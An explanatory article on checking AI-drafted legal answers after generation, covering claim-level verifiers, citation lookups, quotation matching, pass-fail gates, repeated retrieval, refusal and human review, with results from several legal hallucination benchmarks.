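# Checking legal AI answers after they are written: pass-fail gates, repeated retrieval and human review

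## How a legal answer is built from retrieved sources, and where the check comes in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. Researchers at Facebook AI described the method in 2020, using Wikipedia as the store of documents. Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* gives practical reasons why the method suits law. A model relying only on its training cannot reliably cite its sources, and law already has good databases of statutes, cases and regulations, which a provider can update without retraining the model.

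Commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries when Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Some developers have therefore added a step after drafting, in which a program compares the finished answer with the sources and a rule determines what happens to the answer. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) lists three earlier legal AI systems, for Quebec car insurance, Dutch statutes and regulatory text, that draw on retrieved passages but do not test whether the finished answer is faithful to them.

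### From the question to a draft

In an invented example, a landlord asks a legal research tool: "My tenant moved out on 1 March, when the lease ended. When must I return the deposit, and what do I owe if I am late?"

Before anyone asks a question, the provider has cut its legal texts into passages and indexed them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, used passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each sharing 120 tokens with its neighbor so that a sentence at a cut is more likely to appear whole in one of them. They preferred a fixed length to one passage per article because articles of law vary so much in size. As a result, a single passage of a civil code, where articles are short, often held several articles, some of them irrelevant. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, instead divided an Australian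 manual of criminal law by its chapters and subchapters, and cut further only where a section ran past 512 tokens, which left 4,876 passages. Where the cuts fall matters because if a rule and its exception are in different passages, the model may see only the rule.

For each question, a retriever ranks the passages and sends the top few to the model. Keyword retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers such as E5 turn both texts into vectors and look for passages whose vectors are close to the question's, so they can match a question about a "deposit" to a section about "security". Das and colleagues found that BM25 still did better on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Its ten best passages covered 82% to 86% of the content of the reference answers, while E5's covered only 65% to 67%.

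Suppose the landlord's tool finds the right text, section 14 of a tenancy act, which says a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. A landlord who misses the deadline owes the tenant twice the amount withheld. The model drafts: "You must return the deposit by 31 March. If you are late, you owe the tenant three times the amount withheld. The tenant then has two years to sue." It cites section 14 after each sentence.

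### The check on the draft

This draft contains three claims, a claim being the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. A claim is grounded if the source it cites supports it. The 31 March deadline is grounded because it follows from the 30-day period in the act, even though the date itself doesn't appear there. Section 14 contradicts the triple penalty. The two-year limit is unsupported because section 14 doesn't mention lawsuits, but the limit may or may not be correct. A grounded claim can still be wrong, as the deadline would be if the legislature had shortened the period to 21 days last year and the index still held the old text.

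The verifier is the program or model that checks a finished draft against sources. The verifier in *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for long documents, first drops sentences that only serve style or transition. It then uses a small language model to split the rest into claims, and replaces pronouns so that each claim can be understood on its own. For each claim, it retrieves the closest evidence, and a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. The draft's coverage is the share of its claims that are supported, which would be one third for the landlord's answer.

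*Legal-DC* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the answer as a whole. It tests whether the draft relies only on the retrieved passages, whether its legal conclusions agree with them, and whether it omits anything important. A claim-by-claim check would miss an omitted exception because it labels only the claims that appear in the draft.

A gate releases or holds the answer based on the verifier's findings. A strict gate holds the answer if the verifier flags anything, while a looser one tolerates some share of unsupported claims. With either kind, a mistake by the verifier can lead to the wrong decision. If the verifier accepts the triple penalty, perhaps because the draft and the statute use nearly the same words, the result is a false pass, and the landlord may overpay. Flagging 31 March because the date is not in the statute would be a false alarm, which leads to another search or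 takes up some of a lawyer's time.

### Four ways out of the gate

An answer that passes goes to the user and may come with a record of the check. *GANDR* (2026), for example, attaches a claim-by-claim audit trail to every answer it does not refuse.

An answer that fails the check can be repaired. *RH-RAG* turns the failed claims into new search queries (re-retrieval), then rewrites the section using the results (regeneration). *Legal-DC* allows either a supplementary search or a plain rewrite. The landlord's draft needs both. The two-year limit needs a new search, probably in a different statute, while the penalty needs only a rewrite because the retrieved text already contained the correct figure.

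Repair needs a limit. When an answer is rejected, *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), a system for Indian case law, adds the reason to the prompt and lets the model try again at most twice. If the answer still fails, the system withholds it, which is called refusal. The remaining option is escalation, where a person reviews the answer before anyone relies on it. Demir tested a simple version in which two models separately pick the holding that a court cited a case for. The система accepts the pick only if they agree, and otherwise a human reviewer decides.

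*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems in which the model directs its own searches, estimates that checking roughly doubles the response time, because it cannot start until a draft exists. The survey also notes that the verifier cannot correct a claim if the relevant law is missing from the document store.

### Filters before the draft, and tests with known answers

Many systems also use two similar safeguards before the model writes an answer. They turn away questions outside the tool's jurisdiction, or discard weak and repealed passages. These filters are useful, but they can't catch errors the model makes while writing. The landlord's question was a fair one and the retriever found the right section, so no filter on the inputs would have caught "three times" in the answer.

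Developers evaluate a system offline, outside live use, by running it on questions with known answers and counting the errors. RAGChecker, the scoring program that Das and colleagues used, requires the question, the retrieved passages, the system's response and a reference answer. A live verifier has no reference answer, so it can test whether a claim follows from the passages but cannot compare the claim with a known correct answer. Offline evaluation is still the way to measure how often a verifier misses errors and how often the systems it checks produce them.

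### How much goes wrong when retrieval works alone

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The study covers eight systems, which pair each of BM25 and E5 with four language models: GPT-5, GPT-4 (specifically GPT-4o), Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Its own benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions, 149 in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert reviewed every pair. For a second test, an outside legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half on each law, and the study reports these results for the six systems that don't use Mixtral.

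The study's claim-level rate is the share of claims that are faulty, and its answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one faulty claim. The benchmark counts a claim as faulty when neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it, so it does not count a wrong claim that a retrieved passage supports. The table shows the rates, in percent, that Das and colleagues report for the six systems evaluated on both tests.

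| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers | Expert GDPR questions, answers | Expert civil code questions, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
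| BM25 + Llama | 4.6 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| E5 + Llama | 9.5 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

The best system on the benchmark, BM25 with GPT-5, got only 1.5% of its GDPR claims wrong, but 20.1% of its GDPR answers contained an error, mostly because each answer made many claims. The rate per answer matters because a lawyer relies on the whole answer. If each of $n$ claims fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. The system averaged 17.9 claims per GDPR answer, so the formula gives about 24%, close to the observed rate. On the civil code, it averaged 7.5 claims per answer with a fault rate of 1.2% per claim, and the formula gives 9% against an observed 8.3%.

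Of this system's 30 faulty GDPR answers, 15 had exactly one faulty claim. A gate that uses an overall score can miss a single error, because an answer with 17 good claims and one bad one still has 94% coverage. E5 with GPT-5, however, produced one answer with eight faulty claims and another with nine.

Das and colleagues also counted contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones, since a contradicted claim misstates the law while an unsupported one may be true. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the claim-level rate drops from 5.6% to 1.5% when only contradictions count, so most of the flagged claims there were unsupported. I would not rely on these contradiction-only figures, though.

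For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the study reports contradictions in 16.6% of answers but faults of any kind in only 8.3%. These figures can't both be right if contradictions are a subset of faults. The automatic checker used to produce the counts is also poor at detecting contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its results with an expert's labels and found that it detected one of seven real contradictions on the GDPR and eight of 24 on the civil code, and that most of the contradictions it flagged were not real.

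When a question has a false premise, a good answer has to reject that premise first. An example is a question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it has no such requirement. On the benchmark, BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on such questions, but there were only 13 of them. On the expert's false-premise questions, its answer-level error rate was 30.8% for the GDPR and 32.3% for the civil code. The GDPR rate is about double its rate on general research questions (15.6%). The civil code rate is hardly different from its rate on general research questions (30.8%), so the false premise may not have caused the errors there.

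The expert's questions also changed the ranking of the systems. BM25 with GPT-5 went from 8.3% to 33.8% on the civil code, level with E5 and Llama, while E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates on both laws. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carry over, and the Llama systems do remain weak, but a provider that had chosen its system by the benchmark would have chosen badly for this expert's questions.

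### Newer models

All four language models in that study are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Later tests use different questions and scoring, so their figures can't be compared with those in the table, but they show which kinds of error have declined.

Butler and Butler gave 100 difficult criminal law questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. On average, 5.7% of Gemini's answers and 11.3% of GPT-5.2's contained material that the retrieved passages did not support. These rates depended heavily on the retriever. GPT-5.2's rate was 18% with Google's retrieval model, which found the right passage 53% of the time, and 3% with Kanon 2, which found it 86% of the time. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2, so an outside replication would be welcome.

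The strongest models now almost never invent citations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai court cases, and Claude Fable 5.1, answering from memory, cited 6,157 sections of law without inventing one. With a search tool, it also had the top score, 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai bar's grading scale. Applying the law is harder, and even when the prompt included the sections the court relied on, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers.

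Completeness is even harder to achieve. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models search tools and 413 questions on US law, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion the attorneys set and its sources passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. Across all models, 4.3% of runs met every criterion and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to the wrong authority. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026) with 55.8%.

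The gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks passed is wider on the longer legal assignments that Artificial Analysis scores, such as a report on the contracts in a company acquisition. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November 2026, met 94.4% of the criteria but passed only 20.8% of the tasks outright. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so most of the failed answers must have had some other defect, and a verifier that checked only for invented material would have passed them.

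## Checking that a cited authority exists and is quoted correctly

Citations are the easiest part of a legal answer to verify, because a program can look each one up in published records. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified over 1,000 court filings that contain invented citations. Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that most court decisions on AI-fabricated material involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

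Liu and colleagues also gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025, to test whether newer models had solved the problem. Around 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Today's best models probably do better, given Claude Fable 5.1's clean record on Thai statutes, but an answer can still contain a wrong digit or page number even if all its sources are real.

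### One citation, step by step

The US case citation *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter*, 130 S. Ct. 599, 608–09 (2009) begins with the names of the parties. "130 S. Ct. 599" means that the decision starts on page 599 of volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter (a reporter is a published series of court decisions). Pages 608–09 are the pincite, where the reader should find the cited point or quotation. The parentheses hold the year and, for most other courts, the name of the court.

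Liu and colleagues published a record of GPT-5 checking this case in a real appellate brief. The brief uses the short-form citation "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" and quotes two phrases, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs".

A checker first has to extract the citations from the answer. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, does this with a parser that recognizes the pattern of volume, reporter and page. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service does not look up statutes, law journals or back-references such as "id." and "supra". Checking a citation to a tenancy act therefore requires another tool, and any citation that a parser misses goes unchecked.

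The parser then normalizes the citation to a standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations have several meanings. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of these have a case at that volume and page, so the service returns both cases.

The lookup may find one case, several or none, or it may reject the reporter as unknown, as it does with "33 Umbrella 422". GPT-5's first lookup, for 130 S. Ct. 608, found nothing, apparently because page 608 is in the middle of the decision. A crude checker would have reported the citation as invented at this point. GPT-5 tried page 599 instead and found *Mohawk*.

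Next, the case name has to match. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Michigan immigration case in which government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387. The judge looked it up and found *Atkins v. CGI Technologies & Solutions*, a commercial arbitration case. A program that checked only whether a case exists at that citation would have passed it. But the name comparison can't be too literal. In a hands-on trial described in LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), the tool rejected some valid citations because the brief abbreviated the case names.

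The program needs a text with page numbers to check the pincite, but CourtListener's copy of *Mohawk* had none. Late in its run, GPT-5 found a court committee document online that placed "institutional costs" on page 608 and "swallow" on page 605, which is outside the page range cited in the brief. GPT-5 did not decide whether the pincite was correct and did not flag it, so it may have missed a small error.

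The last step is to compare the quotation with the source. GPT-5 searched the stored opinion and marked both phrases as correct.

An exact text search is too strict for many legal quotations. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built a set of questions and answers on Canadian federal statutes, and found that their model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between. Each piece was genuine, but a search for the whole string would have failed. They therefore accept a quotation at any of four levels:

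- The text is identical to the source.
- It is identical once the program ignores spacing and formatting.
- It is identical once the program also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- It consists of separate fragments that all appear word for word in the statute.

If any fragment is missing, the quotation fails. Xu and colleagues later applied this test to a small model they had trained, with the statute in its prompt. Of its 344 quotations, 68.9% matched at the first two levels and 80.2% at any of the four, so a test using only the first two would have wrongly failed about 11%. But a quotation joined from fragments can leave out an "unless" or a "not" and still pass the four-level test. Showing the omitted words beside the quotation would let a reader catch this.

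### What AI agents catch and miss

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems perform these checks. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before they had chatbots, and half of these excerpts contain planted errors. Each of the other 300 pairs a real case with a language model's statement of its holding, the rule the court laid down. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error. Liu and colleagues used 390 of the excerpts for testing.

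GPT-5 and four other models were tested as agents, meaning that each model chose its own next step, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. Each agent could query CourtListener, search inside an opinion or search the web, and it kept a running record of which citations, quotations and holdings were correct, hallucinated or still pending. The tests also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Opus 4.8 with similar tools and a limit of 30 turns.

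GPT-5 flagged 84.4% of the planted errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision). Without tools, its recall was 58.2%. Claude Code had lower recall, at 62.8%, but much higher precision, at 76.1%.

The table shows the percentage recall for each type of error. Precision cannot be calculated by type because the systems did not label the type of error they found.

| Error type | The planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
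|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Random numbers with a made-up reporter | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Wrong case name | The name or citation of another real case | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page reference | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | Synonyms in place of one or two words | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresented holding | A rule that the case does not support | 83.2 | 66.4 |

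The 100% result for non-existent citations probably overstates GPT-5's performance. Liu and colleagues used reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which a lookup service can reject at once. A language model is more likely to invent plausible numbers in a real reporter, and the checker then has to establish that no case is reported at that page.

If the checker has the full opinion, an ordinary text comparison will catch every changed word without a language model, whereas Claude Code missed more than a quarter of the misquotations.

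The published percentages imply that the test set contained 314 planted errors and that GPT-5 missed 49 of them: 25 wrong page references, 22 misrepresented holdings and two misquotations. In 18 of the 49 cases (36.7%), the agent reached the 30-step limit before verifying the citation. Another 15 (30.6%) were reliability failures, in which it returned results in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked some of the text tied to a citation.

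GPT-5 also wasted steps. In 39.7% of excerpts it repeated an identical citation lookup, often after the first had produced nothing useful. A higher step limit would help, and so might a newer model, since this version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000. On long documents, some citations may well remain unchecked when the model reaches the step limit, and a gate that releases anything unflagged would let them through.

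Page references are harder to check, and missing data can't fully explain why. Liu and colleagues blame it because 19.9% of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But in *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, and they still missed many errors. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong page references in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

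Verma also found that the models that caught the most wrong-page citations were not always usable. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of them but also flagged 34.9% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of valid citations but caught 36.5% of the wrong-page ones. Some of the citations counted as misses may not be errors, since a nearby page can support the same point, although legal analysts agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

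Precision would also be lower in ordinary use than on LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of citations are faulty. If each flag is treated as one citation, the published figures imply that GPT-5 flagged roughly 40% of sound citations and Claude Code roughly 6%. At GPT-5.1's error rate in the drafting experiment, 1,000 citations would contain 66 faulty ones. With the same recall, GPT-5 would catch about 55 of them and raise some 370 false alarms, so only one flag in eight would be right. Claude Code would catch about 41 and raise about 60 false alarms. With either system, a lawyer who checked every flag would spend most of that time on sound citations.

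Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source checker that takes about eight minutes per document. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but its results are hard to assess because the announcement doesn't include the share of false citations the checker caught or the number of false alarms.

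### Why "not found" does not mean "invented"

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from their pre-chatbot briefs, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 (about 10%). Most of the unmatched citations give only a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may hold the same decision without that number. In the LawNext trial, genuine citations of this kind produced the same error message as cases the reviewer had made up.

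The LePhantomCite test set has 132 correct citations that are not in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. The stronger agents kept searching after the first lookup failed. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. For example, it found a federal court document that quotes 2006 WL 644442, the citation for the unpublished decision *Walters v. Benedict College*, and marked the citation as correct.

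That was the right verdict, but the method is risky because real court documents also quote fake citations. In 2023, Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis added the full text of the fake case to their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation.

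By June 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. A web search for an invented citation could easily lead to one of these decisions, or to the filing that first used the citation. A checker should therefore accept a citation only when it finds the cited decision itself, not just a document that mentions it. Claude Code came closer to this because it looked for the decision's text when the Westlaw number failed. But it did not verify the number, so a real case with a wrong number could still pass.

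Even a real mismatch may be an ordinary human mistake. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659" and "Fuentes v. Shervin" for "Fuentes v. Shevin". EDRM's *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (2026) describes a dispute in which one side got the name, citation and quotation wrong but traced them all to a real case. The court saw no need to decide whether AI was to blame. Whatever the cause, a gate should try to correct such a citation before discarding the point it supports.

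When a database search doesn't find a cited case, how strongly that suggests the case is fake depends on the country. A recent Canadian case missing from CanLII is much more suspicious than a US case missing from CourtListener, because CanLII is a free national database with generally complete coverage of decisions after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected litigants to check AI citations with "a simple search on CanLII".

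### Citation checks in a working system

The tests so far used briefs with planted errors. *Grounded in Law* (Figueiredo, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on EscavAI, a RAG assistant with real users. EscavAI audits the references in each draft before the user sees the draft. The researchers work for Escavador, the Brazilian legal information company that offers the assistant.

Two programs extract the references, one for legislation and one for case law. A parser then converts each reference into a standard record, with the article, paragraph and item in separate fields. "Lei no 8.666/93", "Lei de Licitações" and "L. 8666" are all recorded as the same law. The system looks up each record and marks it as found, partially found (the law exists but the lookup fails for the cited paragraph) or not found. For each reference it finds, it compares the draft's claim with the official text.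 If the text does not support the claim, the system rewrites the answer, at most twice. Users see the status of each reference.

From its launch to February 2026, the system audited 184,895 answers. The extraction programs recognized a reference in only 22,595 of them (12.2%). The system fully resolved 81.7% of the references to legislation but only 47.1% of those to case law. It compared claims in 14,860 answers with official texts and rewrote 961 of those answers (6.5%).

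Figueiredo and colleagues reviewed a selection of audit records by hand and identified gaps in the case-law index, especially for recent decisions, as the main reason that 52.9% of case-law references did not resolve. That figure therefore should not be read as how often the model invented cases. One legislative reference was not found because it was to article 4 of Brazil's 1946 constitution, which the database doesn't cover. They don't report how many of the roughly 2,250 unresolved case references the model made up.

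The 6.5% has a different weakness because it counts only what the verifier flagged. Some of the 961 rewrites may have replaced sound text, and some of the 13,899 answers that passed may still have misstated the law. The full paper has no independent count of either kind of mistake. It also gives no error rate for the extraction programs, so some of the 162,300 answers with no recognized reference may have contained one that nobody checked.

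A further 7,735 answers contained references, but their claims were never compared with the official text, presumably because the lookup had not found the sources. The answers with the most doubtful citations may therefore have been checked least thoroughly. To estimate how many errors the checks missed, Escavador would need lawyers to review a random sample of the answers it delivered, including those that passed without a flag.

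### When to block and when to warn

Automatic blocking is justified when the checker has the source and the source contradicts the citation. If 724 F. App'x 387 is *Atkins*, the checker should block an answer that cites it as *Taylor v. Hott*. It should also block an answer containing a quotation that is absent from the full text of the decision, provided the comparison allows for formatting and omissions, as Xu and colleagues' does. Both faults are specific enough to send back to the model for correction. Passing these checks doesn't establish that the case supports the point or is still good law.

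An unknown reporter abbreviation is nearly as strong a reason to block a US case citation, because Free Law Project believes its parser covers every one used in American case law. Government agency decisions follow other citation formats and need a separate rule.

A failed lookup in one database normally justifies only a warning. If EscavAI had blocked every answer with an unresolved reference, it would have withheld many answers with genuine citations. The warning should name the database, so that a lawyer who sees "not found in CourtListener" and has a Westlaw subscription knows to search there. A suspect page reference should also trigger only a warning, because models often accept wrong page references and reject correct ones. If the agent runs out of steps, the answer should show which citations were not checked.

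A provider can make a "not found" result more informative by testing its database with citations it knows to be real, separately for each reporter and court. Where the database finds nearly all of them, failure to find a citation is good evidence of an error and can justify blocking the answer.

RAG systems have another advantage over a tool that checks someone else's brief, because they keep a record of the passages the model received. If the model may cite only those passages, as EscavAI's instructions require, a citation that appears in none of them is ungrounded even if the case is real. The gate can hold that answer without consulting an outside database.

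## Checking that the authority supports the claim

A real, accurately quoted case can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. To test for support, a verifier compares each claim in the answer with the passage it cites and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found in the passage. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or entailment checking, because the verifier must decide whether the claim follows from the passage.

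The verifier in *L-MARS* (2025), a legal question-answering system, checks each claim only against the source cited for it. If the link is made up, the claim fails even when another retrieved passage would have supported it. The verifier has separate labels for partial support, missing citations, unreachable sources and claims it could not reach a verdict on. This helps because a dead link needs a different repair from a misread case. But the verifier skips conclusions when it splits the answer into claims, which is risky because a client is likely to act on the conclusion.

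### Splitting the answer without changing it

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four methods of splitting answers into claims, using 396 Microsoft Copilot answers on general topics. Depending on the method, between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the original text. Any detail that a method drops reaches the user unchecked, and VeriScore, which had the 99.2% figure, captured only 56.1% of the checkable details. Claimify, the paper's own method, captured 87.6%.

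Splitting can also remove a condition. "A landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant damaged the property" might become "A landlord may keep the deposit", which is a different rule. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this problem by restoring the missing context and repeating the fact-check. When they used Google Search for evidence, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the method, although some verdicts may have changed because the new search found different evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes keeping the split but rescoring the evidence for each piece against the full original claim.

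Claimify leaves out any sentence whose meaning it cannot determine from the context. That is reasonable in a study of fact-checking, but a legal gate should hold such a sentence for review, because leaving it out of the check would let it pass.

### Why similar wording is not support

A verifier that relies on word overlap can pass an answer that reverses its source and flag a correct paraphrase. Suppose a lease contains the clause "The tenant may not terminate the lease during the first year", and the draft answer reads "The tenant may terminate the lease during the first year." The two sentences share eight of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.89. A correct paraphrase, "The renter cannot end the tenancy in its first twelve months", shares only "the" and "first" with the clause, two of 17 distinct words, or 0.12.

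Embedding similarity compares vectors that represent the two texts, as a dense retriever does. It handles synonyms better, but one small word may barely change the vector. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding scored 0.96, and negating one raised the score to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that compared instructions with their rewrites and raised an alarm if similarity fell below 0.60. The system missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the score at 0.96. Edits from "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect, which is worrying for law because they turn an obligation into a recommendation. The test sets were small and contained no legal texts. Some stronger embedding models separated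 reversals from paraphrases when Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, but the best cutoff varied with that amount, so no single threshold worked well.

An entailment model processes both texts together, and developers train it on pairs that people have labeled as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It can therefore learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. A language model acting as judge does the same task from written instructions. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested all these approaches on general-knowledge answers from ChatGPT. The table shows the results in percent. Sinha set the thresholds of the first four methods to catch about 95% of the hallucinated answers.

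| Method | Hallucinated answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word matching | 95.1 | 98 |
| Embedding similarity | 94.5 | 100 |
| One trained entailment model | 94.2 | 100 |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 67.0 | 7 |

Sinha estimates that embedding similarity would still flag about 78% of sound answers if it caught only 67% of hallucinated ones, as the judge did. The judge's advantage therefore doesn't come only from catching fewer errors. A judge that misses a third of the errors is a poor gate, but this one was GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and a larger, newer one might do better.

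Metropolitansky and Larson also found that GPT-4o did better than an entailment model. On 80 claims they labeled by hand, GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on five, while the entailment model's differed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. Legal text is probably even harder for entailment models. As Verma points out, a legal claim may run over several sentences, its support may be anywhere in a long opinion, and the link between them may depend on analogy or on the scope of a holding.

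The language models in Verma's tests often mistook a shared topic for support, and a model's explanation can hide this mistake. In one test, the draft quoted a case on securities law, but the cited page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a made-up sentence to the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed, GPT-5 explained that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that was not there.

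Verma then told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on topic. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but its false alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. A provider could also make the judging model copy the words it relies on and have a program search for them in the passage. If they are missing, the verdict should not count.

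### Seven models on New York decisions

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) provides the most direct test of this step on legal material. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses explanatory parentheticals, the short notes US lawyers put after a citation to say why the case matters, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

The researchers first had Gemini 3 Flash extract more than 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. They removed quotations and simple factual summaries and kept 180 parentheticals as examples of style. A model then wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. Using the full opinions, it altered these claims to produce about 1,700 contradicted claims and about 850 not-found claims, for a total of 3,396. Seven models received each claim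 with the full opinion and had to label it supported, contradicted or not found.

The main measure is the false entailment rate (FER), the share of faulty claims that a model labels supported:

$$\mathrm{FER}=P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y\in\{-1,0\})$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the model's label, with 1 for supported, −1 for contradicted and 0 for not found. In a gate, each of these errors would be a false pass. The table shows the rates in percent.

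| Model | Contradicted claims | Not-found claims | All faulty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37 | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18 | 9.55 | 3.97 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41 | 8.25 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.95 | 12.60 | 6.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73 | 13.43 | 8.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14 | 11.66 | 9.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42 | 48.76 | 19.21 |

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of not-found claims but only 4.3% of contradicted ones. A verifier can catch a contradicted claim by finding the conflicting passage in the opinion, but it must read the whole opinion to establish that a claim is absent. Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average for not-found claims falls to about 9.9%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted claims.

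The overall rate depends on the mix of errors, and PARCEL has two contradicted claims for every not-found one. Real drafts may have more not-found claims than contradicted ones, as E5 with GPT-5's GDPR answers did in tests by Das and colleagues. If PARCEL had twice as many not-found claims as contradicted ones, GLM's rate would rise from 3.97% to about 6.8% and Kimi's from 4.36% to about 6.3%, reversing their order. A provider should therefore compare the rates for contradicted and not-found claims separately.

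The models rarely rejected supported claims, labeling 97.8% of them correctly. But a model had written these claims to summarize the opinion, so they may be easier to confirm than the sentences in a real draft. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because it is the only model Demir and Canbaz name when describing how they built the dataset. They do not report that lawyers checked the finished labels. Today's best models are stronger than the seven tested and probably make fewer of these errors.

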